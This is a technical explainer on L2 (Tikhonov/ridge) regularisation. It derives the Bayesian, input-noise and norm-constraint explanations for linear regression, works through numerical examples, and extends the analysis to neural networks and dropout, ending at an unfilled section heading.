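# Why L2 weight penalties help: the Bayesian, input-noise and norm-constraint explanations of Tikhonov regularisation

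## The L2 penalty and the three explanations of it

Tikhonov regularisation is a method for fitting a model when the data alone do not determine the answer, or determine it only unreliably. It adds a quadratic penalty to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. The most common form is λ‖w‖², where w is the list of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights), ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Machine-learning practitioners call this an L2 penalty, and statisticians call linear regression with this penalty ridge regression. In neural network training it usually takes the form of weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each training step.

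Models fitted with the L2 penalty often predict new data better than models fitted without it, and there are three explanations for this. The penalty may amount to a prior belief that the weights are small, it may have the same effect as training on noisy inputs, or it may limit how complicated a function the model can represent. In linear regression, all three explanations lead to the same estimator, though they imply different values of λ. In neural networks, they no longer lead to the same estimator.

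### Least squares and where it fails

A training set has n examples, each with p numerical inputs and one target. The inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the targets form a vector y. A linear model with weight vector w predicts Xw, and least squares chooses the w that minimises training error, the average squared error (1/n)‖y − Xw‖² on these examples. The goal is low test error, the same average on new examples from the same source. Targets usually contain random noise, and a model with enough weights can lower its training error by fitting that noise, which will not recur in new data. Training error then keeps falling while test error rises, which is called overfitting.

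The least-squares solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, can be inaccurate when XᵀX is nearly singular. Suppose two inputs, each with mean zero and variance one, have a correlation of 0.99 across 100 examples. The data then contain plenty of information about the sum of their weights but hardly any about the difference, and the corresponding eigenvalues of XᵀX are 199 and 1. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that the expected squared distance between the least-squares weights and the true ones is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of these eigenvalues, where σ² is the variance of the random error in the targets. This is about 1.005σ² here, roughly fifty times the 0.02σ² it would be with uncorrelated inputs. Such fits typically produce weights that are far too large, some of them with the wrong sign.

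If p exceeds n, XᵀX has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution, because infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data with zero error. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the example of genomics, where the inputs are genetic variants and can number in the millions. Some form of regularisation is then essential.

### The ridge estimator

Ridge regression minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

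and has the explicit solution

ŵ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The extra term raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by nλ, so the inverse exists for any λ above zero, even with more weights than examples. In that case, as λ goes to zero, ŵ approaches the shortest of the zero-error solutions. Practitioners normally leave the intercept out of the penalty. They also tend to put the inputs on a common scale first, since measuring an input in different units changes the size of its weight and hence its share of the penalty.

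The singular value decomposition shows what the penalty does to the fit. It breaks X into separate directions. Direction j has a unit vector vⱼ in the space of inputs, a matching unit vector uⱼ with one entry per example, and a singular value dⱼ, which measures how much the training inputs vary along vⱼ. (The dⱼ² are the eigenvalues of XᵀX.) Along vⱼ the least-squares weight is ⟨uⱼ, y⟩/dⱼ, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The ridge weight is the same number multiplied by

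dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + nλ).

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that, in each direction, the fitted values shrink by the same factor as the weights. For the two correlated inputs above, λ = 0.01 gives nλ = 1. The sum of the weights, which is the well-supported direction, then keeps 199/200 of its least-squares value, and their difference keeps half.

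Conventions for λ vary. Here, λ multiplies ‖w‖² when the data loss is an average over the n examples. Hastie, and Hoerl and Kennard, sum the loss instead, so their penalty strength must be divided by n to give λ. With 100 examples, a value of 1 in their formulas corresponds to λ = 0.01. A factor of one half in front of both the loss and the penalty cancels. If only the penalty has the half, the quoted value must also be halved, and if only the loss has it, the value must be doubled. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) note the same factor-of-n mismatch between their formula and one in an earlier paper they draw on.

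### Bias and variance

Suppose the targets really do come from a linear model with true weights β, plus noise of variance σ², and write aⱼ for the component of β along vⱼ. Repeating the experiment with the same inputs and fresh noise would give a different ŵ each time. Bias is the distance from β to the average of those estimates, and variance is their scatter around that average. Along direction j the shrinkage factor gives

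squared bias = (nλ)² aⱼ² / (dⱼ² + nλ)²

variance = σ² dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + nλ)².

In the example, the penalty cuts the variance of the weakly supported direction from σ² to σ²/4 and introduces a squared bias of aⱼ²/4. This lowers the expected squared error in that direction whenever aⱼ² is below 3σ². The variance and bias in the strong direction hardly change. When p exceeds n, some directions have no data, and ŵ is zero in them whatever λ is, so β's entire component in those directions is bias.

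Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always gives a smaller expected squared distance from β than least squares. This is because, as λ increases from zero, variance falls immediately while squared bias is initially flat. Any positive nλ below σ² divided by the largest aⱼ² is guaranteed to help. They acknowledged that β is unknown, so nobody can choose a value guaranteed to help without some assumption about how large β is.

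Their theorem concerns error in the weights, which differs from test error. An error along a weak direction does little harm to predictions if new inputs also vary little in that direction. At the training inputs, noise adds σ²/n to the average squared prediction error of least squares for each direction, strong or weak. Collinearity by itself therefore harms the weights more than the predictions. Predictions suffer when new inputs break the old correlation. They also suffer when p is close to n, because the training inputs then vary little along some directions by chance, while new inputs vary more.

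If each direction could have its own penalty, the formulas above would put the optimum at nλ = σ²/aⱼ², which does not depend on dⱼ. Hoerl and Kennard also reached this result. A single shared λ has to compromise between directions. Timmermans and Alvarez derive a condition for the best shared λ, judged by prediction error, that amounts to replacing aⱼ² with a weighted average over directions, so the best λ depends on the direction of β as well as its length. In their small worked case, with ten examples and five inputs, the best penalty changed with the principal direction of the inputs that the true weights lay along.

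In practice σ² and β are both unknown, so users choose λ by measuring error on held-out data or by cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion through the training set. Hastie illustrates this with a simulation of 100 examples and 54 inputs, in which the true linear function accounts for 77% of the variance of the targets. He calls the least-squares weights "wild". Ridge weights at the best λ were much closer to the true weights and predicted better, and cross-validation found a reasonable λ from the training data alone. James–Stein shrinkage, which multiplies all the least-squares weights by one common factor, did poorly on the same data. This is a single simulated problem, but the result is consistent with the formula, where much of ridge's advantage comes from shrinking some directions more than others.

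### Where the penalty came from

The method began with integral equations, in which one tries to recover an unknown function from a smoothed version of it. Such problems are called ill-posed because very different functions can produce almost identical smoothed data, so a tiny measurement error can ruin the reconstruction. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Tikhonov-Phillips regularization* credits D. L. Phillips and A. N. Tikhonov with the remedy, developed in the early 1960s, of minimising the misfit plus a multiple of the squared size of the solution. Tikhonov (1963), *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, brought the name "regularization" into use. Tikhonov measured size with a norm that also counts derivatives, and Phillips penalised only the second derivative, so both favoured smooth solutions rather than small coefficients. Neither used the plain sum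 of squares that now goes by Tikhonov's name. The general form of the penalty, ‖Γw‖², can still favour smooth solutions if the matrix Γ is chosen to do so.

Arthur Hoerl proposed the regression version, ridge regression, in 1962, and his 1970 paper with Robert Kennard made it a standard tool. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) traces the name to a ridge that the technique had to deal with, but Hoerl and Kennard attribute it to the method's mathematical resemblance to the way analysts portray quadratic response functions.

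Neural-network researchers arrived by another road. Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986), in *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, trained a small network to tell rising from level signals in noisy artificial spectrograms, and at every update they shrank each weight by 0.001% of its value. They observed that this amounts to penalising the sum of squared weights. For plain gradient descent the equivalence is a line of algebra: the gradient of λ‖w‖² is 2λw, so a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − 2ηλ before it adds the effect of the data. (It fails for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient weight by weight.)

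Plaut and colleagues used weight decay to remove unneeded weights and make the learned features easier to interpret, not to improve generalisation. When their network overfitted a fixed set of 1,000 training examples, they dealt with it by continually generating new ones. In 1988, Hanson and Pratt's *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* described weight decay as already in general use, largely on ad hoc grounds, and placed it in the same family as ridge regression.

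*A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) was the first sustained attempt to explain weight decay's effect on test error. Krogh and Hertz credited Geoffrey Hinton with observing the effect in 1987, and analysed a linear network. In such a network, decay removes the part of the weights that the training data cannot determine, and a well-chosen strength also suppresses some of the noise in the targets. They also trained a network of about 8,400 weights to pronounce English words. Decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 unseen words, but reduced the share of wrong phonemes by less. Strengths from 0.00005 to 0.0001 in their units gave nearly the same curves, so the experiment confirms that decay can help but does little to test their formula for the best strength.

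### Three explanations, three recommendations

The Bayesian explanation starts from a prior belief that each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If the noise in the targets is also Gaussian, with variance σ², the most probable weight vector given the data (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) is the ridge estimate with λ = σ²/(nτ²). On this view, the penalty helps because real weights tend to be about as small as the prior implies. Hoerl and Kennard mentioned this reading in 1970, and *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, 1990) interprets a related penalty for neural networks in the same way.

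In the input-noise explanation, each training example is replaced by many copies, with independent noise of variance s² added to every input coordinate and the target left unchanged. Least squares on the enlarged set gives, on average, the ridge estimate with λ = s². The penalty would then help by making predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Hastie calls the construction somewhat artificial, but likens it to the routine training of image classifiers on slightly rotated or recoloured pictures. Reed and Marks (1999) give a related reason for neural networks in *Neural Smithing*, which is that large weights tend to make the output change sharply when the input changes slightly.

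The norm-constraint explanation relies on the fact that every ridge solution is also the best fit among all weight vectors no longer than some limit c. Lowering c reduces the set of functions the model can represent, which makes the model less able to fit noise. Krogh and Hertz used this idea for nonlinear networks, arguing that the shortest solution is in a loose sense the simplest. They conceded that nobody could prove in general that it was the best choice.

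Each explanation implies a different way to set λ. If σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the Bayesian formula gives λ = 0.01, and so does input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100,000 examples, the Bayesian value drops to 0.0001 because the data outweigh the prior more heavily, while the input-noise value stays at 0.01 because it does not depend on the amount of data. Under the norm constraint, c is fixed, and λ is whatever value holds the weights to that length on the given data.

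The three explanations also differ on when to drop the penalty. Under the Bayesian account, it becomes negligible once data are plentiful, and it is unnecessary if the targets contain no noise and the data determine every weight. Under the input-noise account, the reason to remove it would be that small changes in the input should change the output, not that the targets are clean or the dataset is large. A norm limit is redundant once the unpenalised fit satisfies it, either because the data are good enough or because something else in the training procedure keeps the weights small.

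## Proofs for linear regression: three routes to one estimator

The three explanations start from different problems, but in linear regression each problem reduces in a few lines to minimising (1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

### A Gaussian prior on the weights

The Bayesian derivation assumes Gaussian label noise of variance σ² and an independent Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each weight. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Its negative logarithm, up to a constant, is

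‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) + ‖w‖² / (2τ²).

Multiplying by 2σ²/n does not change the minimiser and gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/(nτ²). The factor 1/n arises because every example contributes a term to the likelihood, while the prior contributes only once.

The negative log posterior is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian, with covariance σ²(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹, and the MAP estimate is also the posterior mean. For any estimate, the expected squared distance from the true weights under the posterior is the total posterior variance plus the squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean. If the prior and noise model are right, no other estimator therefore has a lower average squared error, which is not guaranteed for MAP estimates in general. The MAP estimate's predictions at new inputs are optimal in the same sense, because they are linear in w.

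Part of this result holds even when the weights and noise are not Gaussian. The average squared error of an estimator that is linear in y depends only on the means, variances and correlations of the weights and the noise. Ridge with λ = σ²/(nτ²) is therefore the best linear estimator whenever the weights are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is uncorrelated with variance σ². However, some nonlinear estimator may do better when the weights and noise are not Gaussian.

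### Fresh noise on the inputs

The input-noise derivation needs no prior. Add to each training input xᵢ a random vector ξᵢ, independent of the data, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance s². The expected squared error on that example is

E(yᵢ − (xᵢ + ξᵢ)ᵀw)² = (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² + s²‖w‖².

The cross-term, −2(yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)ξᵢᵀw, averages to zero, and the average of (ξᵢᵀw)² is s²‖w‖². This is the same for every example, so the noise adds exactly s²‖w‖² to the average loss, and λ = s². The noise need not be Gaussian or small. For neural networks, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) established a related equivalence that holds only in the limit of low noise.

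The section *Robust approximation* in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* covers noise with any covariance. If the noise vectors have covariance matrix C, the penalty becomes wᵀCw, which is the general Tikhonov form ‖Γw‖² with ΓᵀΓ = C. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights of noisier inputs more. The textbook sums the loss over examples, so its penalty strength should equal n times the noise variance, but its closing remark on Tikhonov regularisation omits the n.

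In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derive the same penalty as a special case of a formula that also covers other kinds of noise and other loss functions. Dropout, for example, sets each input to zero with probability δ and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − δ. In linear regression, this is equivalent to ridge regression on rescaled inputs. If every input has a mean square of one, λ = δ/(1 − δ), so dropping 10% of the inputs corresponds to λ of about 0.11. The exact match with ridge depends on the squared loss. For logistic regression, they found that additive noise gives approximately an L2 penalty multiplied by a measure of the model's uncertainty in its predictions, so the penalty is smaller when predictions are confident.

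These results concern the average over the noise, and training on one fixed noisy copy of the data does not minimise that average. If U is the matrix of noise actually added, least squares on the copy minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² − (2/n)(y − Xw)ᵀUw + (1/n)‖Uw‖².

The middle term has mean zero, but it is not zero for a particular U, and least squares will favour weights that use it to reduce the sum. The last term is close to s²‖w‖² only if UᵀU/n is close to s²I, which requires many more examples than weights. With 100 examples and 50 weights, the eigenvalues of UᵀU/n for Gaussian noise range from roughly 0.09s² to 2.9s², so the penalty is far too weak in some directions and too strong in others. When p is at least n, least squares can fit the noisy copy with zero error, just as it could fit the original.

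More copies bring the result closer to ridge. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied a model that uses random features in place of the raw inputs, where training adjusts only the weights on those features. In their analysis, adding Gaussian noise to the data becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise draws tends to infinity. The analysis relies on an unproved conjecture, but their simulations agreed with it at moderate sizes. Training programs usually draw new noise at every gradient step. Each noisy gradient then equals the ridge gradient on average, so with a small enough learning rate the weights settle close to the ridge solution.

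### A limit on the length of the weights

The norm-constraint derivation involves no probability at all. The problem is to minimise (1/n)‖y − Xw‖² over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ c. If the least-squares solution (or the shortest one, when there are many) is already within the limit, it is the answer and λ = 0. Otherwise the best w has length exactly c, because moving towards the least-squares solution would lower the error. The method of Lagrange multipliers then turns the problem into a search for the stationary point of

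(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ(‖w‖² − c²),

where λ, the multiplier, is positive. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + nλI)w = Xᵀy, which is the ridge equation.

To find λ, write the squared length of the ridge solution in terms of the singular value decomposition:

‖ŵ‖² = Σⱼ dⱼ²⟨uⱼ, y⟩² / (dⱼ² + nλ)².

This falls steadily as λ increases, so exactly one λ brings it down to c². That value depends on the targets as well as the inputs, so a second dataset with the same inputs but fresh label noise would have a different λ for the same c. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the minimum training error falls as c² increases.

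For any one dataset, penalised and constrained fitting are therefore interchangeable. But the proof also holds when the targets are pure noise, so it cannot show that a short weight vector predicts well, or which c to use. The Bayesian derivation does give a result about error if the prior is right. The input-noise derivation gives one if inputs after training carry noise that the original training inputs did not.

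### The three strengths on one problem

The difference is easy to calculate when the inputs are uncorrelated. Let XᵀX = nI, with n = 100, p = 50 and σ² = 1, and let the true weight vector β have squared length 1. Each least-squares weight is then its true value plus independent noise of variance σ²/n = 0.01. The expected squared error summed over the 50 weights is 0.50, half the squared length of β.

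Ridge divides every least-squares weight by 1 + λ. The squared bias is therefore λ²/(1 + λ)² and the variance 0.5/(1 + λ)², which makes the expected squared weight error

(λ² + 0.5) / (1 + λ)².

For the Bayesian formula, spreading a squared length of 1 evenly over 50 weights gives a prior variance of τ² = 1/50 = 0.02, so λ = 1/(100 × 0.02) = 0.5. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to λ to zero gives the same λ. At that value, the error is 0.75/2.25 = 0.333, which equals the total posterior variance, 50 × 1/(100 + 50).

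For the norm constraint, we assume the user knows the true length and sets c = 1. The least-squares weights have an expected squared length of 1.5, with 1 from β and 0.5 from noise. Shrinking a vector with that squared length to length 1 requires 1 + λ = √1.5, so λ is about 0.22 and the error about 0.37. For the input-noise rule, we set s² = 0.1, a tenth of the mean square of each input.

| Rule | λ | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared weight error |
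|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Input noise, s² = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.413 | 0.421 |
| Norm limit at the true length | 0.22 | 0.034 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| Gaussian prior, τ² = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |

All three penalties improve on least squares. Input noise could also reach 0.333, but only with s² = 0.5, and its derivation gives no reason to choose that value. The norm limit shrinks too little even though it uses the correct length, because the best estimate is shorter than β. At λ = 0.5, the best estimate's expected squared length is 1.5/2.25 = 0.667. Part of any noisy estimate's length comes from error in the wrong directions, so an estimate as long as β contains too much error. The λ for the norm limit also varies between datasets. The squared length of the least-squares weights has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, and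 a shift of one standard deviation down or up moves λ to about 0.13 or 0.31.

The example favours the Bayesian rule because it supplies the right σ² and τ². Every direction also has the same singular value, so one λ suits every β of length 1. Timmermans and Alvarez's general condition for the best λ also gives 0.5 here. When p exceeds n, the best λ can be negative. Because σ² and β are usually unknown, Timmermans and Alvarez estimate both from preliminary fits and then solve their condition iteratively. On synthetic data, this method came close to the lowest achievable test error across a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels.

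### Worst-case noise

The input-noise derivation averages over perturbations. A stricter approach is to choose the weights that minimise the error under the worst perturbation of a given size. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) applied this approach to least squares with bounded errors in the data. They interpreted the result as Tikhonov regularisation with a rigorous way to compute its strength. The method takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition.

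When only the inputs are uncertain, the calculation is short. Let the true input matrix be X + Δ, where the largest singular value of Δ is at most a. By the triangle inequality, ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ cannot exceed ‖y − Xw‖ + a‖w‖. One particular Δ reaches this bound. Writing r for the residual y − Xw, it is −a rwᵀ/(‖r‖‖w‖), which lengthens the residual without turning it. The worst-case problem is therefore to minimise

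‖y − Xw‖ + a‖w‖,

in which neither norm is squared. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, prove a general version of this, and show that the result is the same if a limits the square root of the sum of Δ's squared entries instead.

Setting the gradient to zero shows that the solution, when it and its residual are nonzero, is a ridge estimate with

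λ = a‖y − Xŵ‖ / (n‖ŵ‖).

So the unsquared penalty produces the same family of estimates as the squared one, but the λ that corresponds to a given a depends on the data. Noisier targets leave larger residuals, which raises λ even if a stays the same. As the dataset grows, λ stays roughly constant if a grows in proportion to √n, which it would if the perturbation of each example stayed the same size.

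Guarding against the worst-case noise shrinks the weights much more than averaging over noise of the same size. In the example above, a random noise matrix with s² = 0.1 typically has a largest singular value of about 5.4. Guarding against the worst matrix of that size gives a λ of about 0.59, compared with 0.1 for averaging. The larger value happens to be near the best λ for these numbers, but this would not hold at another noise level. The squared entries of the same noise matrix sum to about 500, so if we limit Δ by that sum instead, a = √500, or 22.4. The worst Δ then concentrates all of this in a single direction, and the best response is to set every weight to zero, as it is for any a above about 8.7.

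This protection can make the fit worse when the perturbations are not the worst ones. *Robust approximation* tests the methods on a 50 × 20 matrix with roughly 10% uncertainty, using 100,000 random perturbations. The least-squares residual ranged from about 0.52 to 4.9, while the worst-case solution kept it between 2.0 and 2.6. A Tikhonov solution with a fixed penalty also varied much less than least squares. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) describes worst-case fits as usually unsatisfactory on average. Although average and worst-case noise both lead to ridge estimates, the choice between them depends on which errors the user expects.

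Limiting the perturbation of each example separately gives a different objective, which *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares with ridge. If each input vector can move by a distance of at most δ, the worst-case loss is the average of (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀw| + δ‖w‖)². Expanding the square gives the usual loss, an L2 penalty of strength δ², and a cross-term equal to 2δ‖w‖ times the average absolute residual. A random noise vector has a typical length of s√p. If δ equals that length, the L2 penalty alone is p times as strong as the one from averaging over the noise.

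On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the worst-case weights changed with δ much as ridge weights change with λ. However, the worst-case weights reached exactly zero at a finite δ, whereas ridge weights only approach zero. When p exceeds n, the worst-case solution for every δ below a threshold is the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, so a small amount of worst-case noise does not stop the model from fitting label noise. Ridge reaches that vector only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

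Ribeiro and colleagues also proved an error bound for a δ that the user can choose without knowing σ². The bound applies when δ limits the change in each input coordinate. The penalty then uses the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, so the result does not cover ridge. In a test on wheat genetics, a model fitted with a δ based on this bound predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

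### Gribonval's objection

People often describe a fit that minimises squared error plus a penalty φ(w) as the MAP estimate under a prior whose negative logarithm is φ, up to scale. Rémi Gribonval objects that the same fit may be a different kind of Bayesian estimate under a different prior. Earlier work had shown that, for removing Gaussian noise from a signal, the posterior mean under any prior solves some penalised least-squares problem. *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* (2013), by Gribonval and Pierre Machart, extended this result to general linear problems, including regression. The penalty in such a problem is usually not the negative logarithm of the prior used to compute the posterior mean.

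The lasso, for example, is the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. The posterior mean under that prior generally sets none to exactly zero. Someone who believes in the Laplace prior and wants the lowest average squared error should therefore not use the lasso, even though its penalty appears to match that belief.

With Gaussian label noise, the ridge estimate is both the peak and the mean of the posterior under a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/(nλ). If XᵀX is invertible, no other prior makes it the posterior mean. The simplest case, in which each weight is observed once with Gaussian noise, shows why. The posterior mean is then the observation plus σ² times the slope of the log density of the observations. Ridge multiplies every observation by the same factor, so the slope must be proportional to the observation, which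 means the observations are Gaussian. Since the noise is Gaussian, the weights must be too.

This argument assumes Gaussian noise, but using a squared-error loss is not evidence that the noise is Gaussian. *On Bayesian Estimation And Proximity Operators*, a later paper by Gribonval and Nikolova, gives explicit counterexamples to the common belief that it is. For a simple example, suppose we observe y = w + ε once, where w and ε are independent draws from the same distribution with a finite mean. By symmetry, w and ε have the same posterior mean given y. These two means sum to y, so the posterior mean of w is y/2. This is the ridge estimate with λ = 1, whatever the shape of the distribution.

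So the objection doesn't affect the Gaussian derivation, but it weakens any argument that the weights must have a Gaussian distribution because ridge works well. In the worked example, ridge's expected error depends only on the length of β. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.333 whether all 50 weights equal 0.14 or one weight equals 1 and the rest are zero. In the second case, keeping only the least-squares weights larger than 0.28 in absolute value would reduce the error to about 0.03. We can therefore infer something about the typical size of the weights from ridge's good performance, but hardly anything about the shape of their distribution.

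### How λ should change with the data

In the worked example, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 lowers the Bayesian λ from 0.5 to 0.005 but leaves the input-noise λ at 0.1. Least squares now has an expected squared weight error of 0.005, and the Bayesian λ improves on it only slightly. The input-noise λ, which improved on least squares with 100 examples, now gives an error of 0.0124, about two and a half times that of least squares.

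That comparison assumes clean test inputs. Suppose instead that noise of variance q affects each coordinate of the test inputs but not the training inputs. If the clean test inputs are uncorrelated with mean square one, as in training, the expected test error is σ² plus the squared weight error plus q‖ŵ‖². Minimising this gives

1 + λ = (1 + λ_B)(1 + q),

where λ_B is the Bayesian value. With q = 0.1, the best λ is 0.65 for 100 examples and 0.1055 for 10,000. As n increases further it approaches q, so the input-noise rule with s² = q becomes correct. This large-n result also holds for correlated inputs, because the quantity to minimise is then the clean test error plus q‖w‖². It does not hold if the training inputs already contain the same noise as the test inputs. Least squares then learns smaller weights from the noisy data by itself, and the need for an extra penalty disappears as n grows.

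If the norm limit c is at least ‖β‖, λ tends to zero as the number of examples grows. When c equals ‖β‖ and there are 10,000 examples, the least-squares weights satisfy the limit in about 40% of datasets, and λ is zero in those datasets. If c is less than ‖β‖, λ tends to a positive value, which is ‖β‖/c − 1 for uncorrelated inputs with mean square one, and the resulting bias remains however many examples are added.

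If the prior variance of each weight, τ², stays fixed, the Bayesian λ does not depend on p. If additional weights share a fixed total squared length, τ² falls as 1/p and λ rises in proportion to p. The table lists these predictions, with s², c and the prior's assumptions held fixed unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Gaussian prior: λ = σ²/(nτ²) | Averaged input noise: λ = s² | Norm limit: ‖w‖ ≤ c |
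|---|---|---|---|
| More examples (n) | Falls as 1/n | No change | Falls to zero if c is at least ‖β‖; otherwise levels off above zero |
| More weights (p), same n | No change for fixed τ²; proportional to p for fixed ‖β‖² | No change | Rises, because label noise lengthens the unpenalised weights |
| More label noise (σ²) | Rises in proportion to σ² | No change | Rises, for the same reason |
| Noise in the test inputs only (variance q) | No change | Set s² = q, which is the best value when n is large | No change unless the user lowers c |

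## Proofs for neural networks: where the three explanations separate

In linear regression, input noise gave an exact L2 penalty because the model was linear in its inputs, and the MAP estimate was also the posterior mean because the model was linear in its weights. Neural networks are generally not linear in either their inputs or their weights. The norm constraint still leads to an L2 penalty, but in many networks, weight vectors with small norms can represent the same functions as those with large norms.

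### Bishop's theorem

Bishop worked out what small input noise does to a network trained on squared error. For a network with one output f(x), a Taylor expansion around a training input x gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξᵀ∇f(x) + ½ ξᵀH(x)ξ,

where ∇f(x) contains the slopes of the output with respect to each input and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives. As before, the noise ξ has mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance s². Subtracting the target y, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

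E(f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + s²‖∇f(x)‖² + s²(f(x) − y) tr H(x),

where tr H(x) is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xⱼ². The approximation leaves out higher powers of the noise. With several outputs, the terms for each output add up, and ‖∇f(x)‖² becomes the sum of the squared entries of the input Jacobian.

The slope term is never negative, but the curvature term can have either sign. Where the prediction is too high, for example, a network could lower this approximate loss without limit by curving sharply downwards. Bishop argued that the curvature term can nevertheless be dropped. Let m(x) be the average target at x. With unlimited data, averaging over the targets at each x replaces f(x) − y with f(x) − m(x). A sufficiently flexible network trained without noise would learn m exactly, and small noise moves the best f away from m by an amount of order s². At the minimum, the curvature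 term is therefore of order s⁴, whereas the slope term is of order s². The individual errors f(x) − y need not be small, because label noise averages out. This leaves the objective

average of (f(x) − y)² + s² × average of ‖∇f(x)‖²,

which is a Tikhonov penalty on the function's slopes.

However, this argument shows only that the two objectives have nearly the same minimum value, not that the same function minimises both. Near the minimum, changing f by order s² changes the other terms by only order s⁴, the same order as the discarded term, so the discarded term can still move the minimum. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian variable, m(x) = x² and s² = 0.1. Training on noisy inputs then gives 0.83x² + 0.09, while the slope penalty gives 0.83x² + 0.17. Both flatten the parabola by almost the same amount but shift it by different amounts. If m is linear, the two solutions agree to order s². *The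 Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) likewise describes the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those used in regularisation.

### Slopes are not weights

For a linear model, ∇f(x) = w and all higher derivatives are zero, so the formula reduces to the exact penalty s²‖w‖². A two-layer network has the form f(x) = vᵀφ(Wx), where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit. Its slopes are

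∇f(x) = Wᵀ(φ′(Wx) ⊙ v),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They depend on x and on products of weights from different layers.

The simplest example is f(x) = w₁w₂x. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a slope of 1, so training with input noise penalises them equally. Their squared lengths are 2 and 100.01, so an L2 penalty strongly favours the first. Large weights can also produce very small slopes. The function tanh(10x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0 but is almost flat at x = 1, so the slope penalty depends on where the training inputs lie.

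### Noise penalties for classification

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative log probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, a network typically computes a score a(x) and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Bishop's argument then gives the penalty

(s²/2) × average of ‖∇p‖² / (p(1 − p)) = (s²/2) × average of p(1 − p)‖∇a‖².

The two forms are equal because ∇p = p(1 − p)∇a. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) derived a version for any number of classes. Their formula weights the squared Jacobian by the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and it also covers noise added to hidden layers.

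In logistic regression, a(x) = xᵀw, so the penalty becomes

(s²/2)‖w‖² × average of p(1 − p),

which is the formula that Wager and colleagues derived. It does not require Bishop's argument about the minimum. The label enters the loss only through its product with the score, and noise leaves the average score unchanged, so the exact noise penalty does not depend on the labels at all.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. A longer weight vector can therefore have a smaller penalty if it makes the predictions confident enough, whereas an L2 penalty always increases with length. But Wager and colleagues found that the formula underestimates the true penalty for very confident predictions. For an example one unit from the decision boundary and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, increasing the length of w from 2 to 10 cuts the approximate penalty from about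 0.05 to 0.0006, while the exact penalty stays near 0.06. For still longer weight vectors, the exact penalty grows in proportion to their length. The small-noise approximation therefore exaggerates the advantage of confident predictions.

Dropout gives a different penalty for logistic regression. With dropout probability δ, it is approximately

δ / (2(1 − δ)) × average over examples of p(1 − p) Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ².

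An input that is zero in an example adds nothing to the dropout penalty for that example, so rare but informative inputs can keep large weights. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of test cases with an active informative input, compared with 66% for an L2 penalty. Over all test cases, the figures were 55% and 53%.

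### How well Bishop's conditions hold

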